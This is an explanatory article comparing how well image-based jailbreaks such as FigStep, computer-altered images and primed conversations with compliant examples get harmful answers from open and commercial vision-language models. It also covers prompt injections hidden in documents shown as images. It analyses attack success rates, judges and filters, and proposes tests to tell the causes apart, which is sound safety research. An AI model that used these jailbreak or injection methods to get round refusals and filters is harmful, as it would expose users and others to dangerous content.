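Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For these tests they used images altered by computer to weaken refusals, not FigStep. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 15.8% of these requests and Gemini to 19.7%, compared with 26.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When eight examples of harmful questions with compliant answers came first, the rates rose to 44.5%, 47.1% and 57.7%. So current commercial models can still give harmful answers to requests with images, at least when the rest of the conversation encourages it.

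The commercial models also faced a weaker version of the attack, which may explain part of their advantage. Altering an image in this way requires access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI and Google don't provide. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues therefore prepared the images on MiniGPT-4 and reused them on the commercial models.

Other researchers have tested Claude and Gemini on images of text, but with different prompts, and Claude's results varied widely with image quality.

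### Why the numbers don't form one curve

GPT-4V's 34%, GPT-4o's 48% and Qwen3-VL-8B's 15% measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend.

| | GPT-4V and GPT-4o | 2026 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 from SafeBench | FigStep, number not stated |
| What counts as a success | Any harmful reply in ten tries on GPT-4V | Average over five runs |
| Judge | Human readers, as in the main FigStep experiment | GPT-5 |
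| Typed version | Yes | No |

The number of tries could reverse the order. If each try on Qwen3-VL-8B had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be

$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%.$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because some questions are easier than others. GPT-4V's average over single tries is between 3.4% and 34%. Qwen3-VL-8B's 15% falls inside that range, so these results don't show which model was safer.

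Even two 2026 studies of the same model reported different results. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 15.0% of FigStep requests in the test by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, but 28.6% in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, who used it as the starting point for a defence. A difference that large between results from two different years could look like substantial progress.

Without a typed baseline, a lower FigStep rate could mean that a model refuses more harmful requests in every form or only that it refuses more of those shown as images. The choice of prompts can also reverse the gap between typed requests and images. GPT-4o answered more FigStep requests than typed ones, but it answered fewer of Cisco's prompts when they were shown as images.

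For open models, the fall is large enough that some of these problems probably don't explain all of it. By human count, the 2023 models answered between about 60% and 82% of FigStep questions in a single try. Subtracting 20 points, roughly the difference that an automatic judge made, leaves at least 40%, still well above the 11.5% to 28% of the 2026 models. This correction is rough because GPT-5 is a different judge and may be stricter or more lenient, but it would have to be very different to remove the whole gap.

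No similar correction is possible for commercial assistants without FigStep results for the newer ones. GPT-5's better scores on OpenAI's image test are consistent with a fall in FigStep's success rate, but that test doesn't separate requests written as text in images from other image inputs.

### Better refusal training

One explanation for lower rates is that models have learned to refuse harmful requests in any form. The best evidence for this comes from open models, which Zhang, Mistry and colleagues ran on their own computers without any company's scanner. Whatever kept Qwen3-VL-8B from answering most FigStep requests must therefore have been in the model.

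The model's low rate could have several causes. It might have learned from harmful requests shown as images, or its refusals of typed text might have carried over to images. It might also have failed to follow some of the requests. But Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 95.1% of a set of requests shown as images, so outright refusals probably account for much of its low rate.

The evidence for commercial assistants is less direct. In 2023, OpenAI trained a model using requests in which pictures replaced a few words, and the model then refused nearly all requests for illicit advice. OpenAI's scores on later image tests improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI describes these as tests of the model's output, which suggests that better training contributed to the improvement. Neither result is specific to requests written out in a picture.

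### Filters outside the model

A filter can lower the attack success rate without changing the model. OpenAI's 2023 scanner is the clearest documented example. It would work best on large, plain text that a recognition tool reads easily, such as the text in FigStep's standard images.

Variants designed to avoid scanning worked better, which suggests that the filter did stop some FigStep requests. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the variants also changed the model's input, and a change that hides text from a scanner may also make the model less likely to detect harm.

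Even with the provider's extra safety filters turned off, GPT-4o answered few of Cisco's prompts when they were shown as images, so filters can't explain every low rate for commercial models. Either the model refused most of these prompts, or the jailbreaks stopped working as images.

### Following instructions in images

The last possibility is that models are less likely to follow an instruction in an image than a typed one. *Render Before Reading* tested this with 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The researchers typed one instruction and put the other in an image, varying which one was typed and which came first, for 420 queries per model.

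All six models mostly followed the typed instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow it as the instruction in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely. The Kimi-K2.6 ratio is imprecise because the model followed the image's instruction only about once in 420 queries, so one more such case would roughly halve the ratio.

*Render Before Reading* traces the preference for typed instructions to *instruction tuning*, the stage of training that teaches a model to do what users ask. The researchers tested models before and after this stage with *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a document that the model is processing for someone else. On Qwen3.5-9B, instruction tuning raised the success rate of injections from 2.4% to 69.0% when the document was typed, but only from 0% to 4.8% when it was an image. When the researchers then trained three open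 models on harmless instructions shown as images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 points, although the training contained no attacks.

The same preference protects some commercial models. When the researchers turned documents with hidden instructions into images, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 55.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could still answer questions about the documents.

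This preference for typed instructions may weaken text jailbreaks when they are shown as images, but it is a poor explanation for a fall in FigStep's success rate, because FigStep's command is typed. Gong and colleagues describe the text and image in a prompt injection as being in a "power struggle", whereas in FigStep they support each other. The typed instruction tells the model to complete the list in the picture, so a preference for typed instructions should make the model more likely to comply.

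A further problem is that the six models showed this preference only when the two instructions conflicted. The experiment also compares models from roughly the same period, so it can't show that the preference has grown since 2023. The preference may even weaken if developers train assistants to use computers from screenshots, because that training could make them more likely to follow text in images. *Render Before Reading* found that a little training of this kind is enough to have that effect.

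### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about the same small set of tests.

| If the main cause is | Harmful request shown as an image | Harmless request in the same format | Harmful request with filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusal training | The model refuses | The model answers | The model still refuses |
| An outside filter | The filter blocks it | The model answers | The model answers |
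| Weaker instruction-following | The model describes or ignores it | The model describes or ignores it too | No change |

An attack success rate combines all of these outcomes into one number. A useful test would record them separately and use the same typed baseline, number of tries and judge for every model.

Besides measuring over-refusal, the harmless requests help explain why a model refuses harmful ones. If a model completes a harmless list in FigStep's format but refuses a harmful one, it can read the picture and follow the typed instruction, so weak instruction-following doesn't explain the refusal. Running both requests with the filter off would show whether the model or the filter caused the refusal.

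OpenAI could run this comparison on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and its current models if it has kept the older ones. Outside researchers can run it only on models that are still available and whose provider either lets them turn off its filters or marks the requests a filter blocked.
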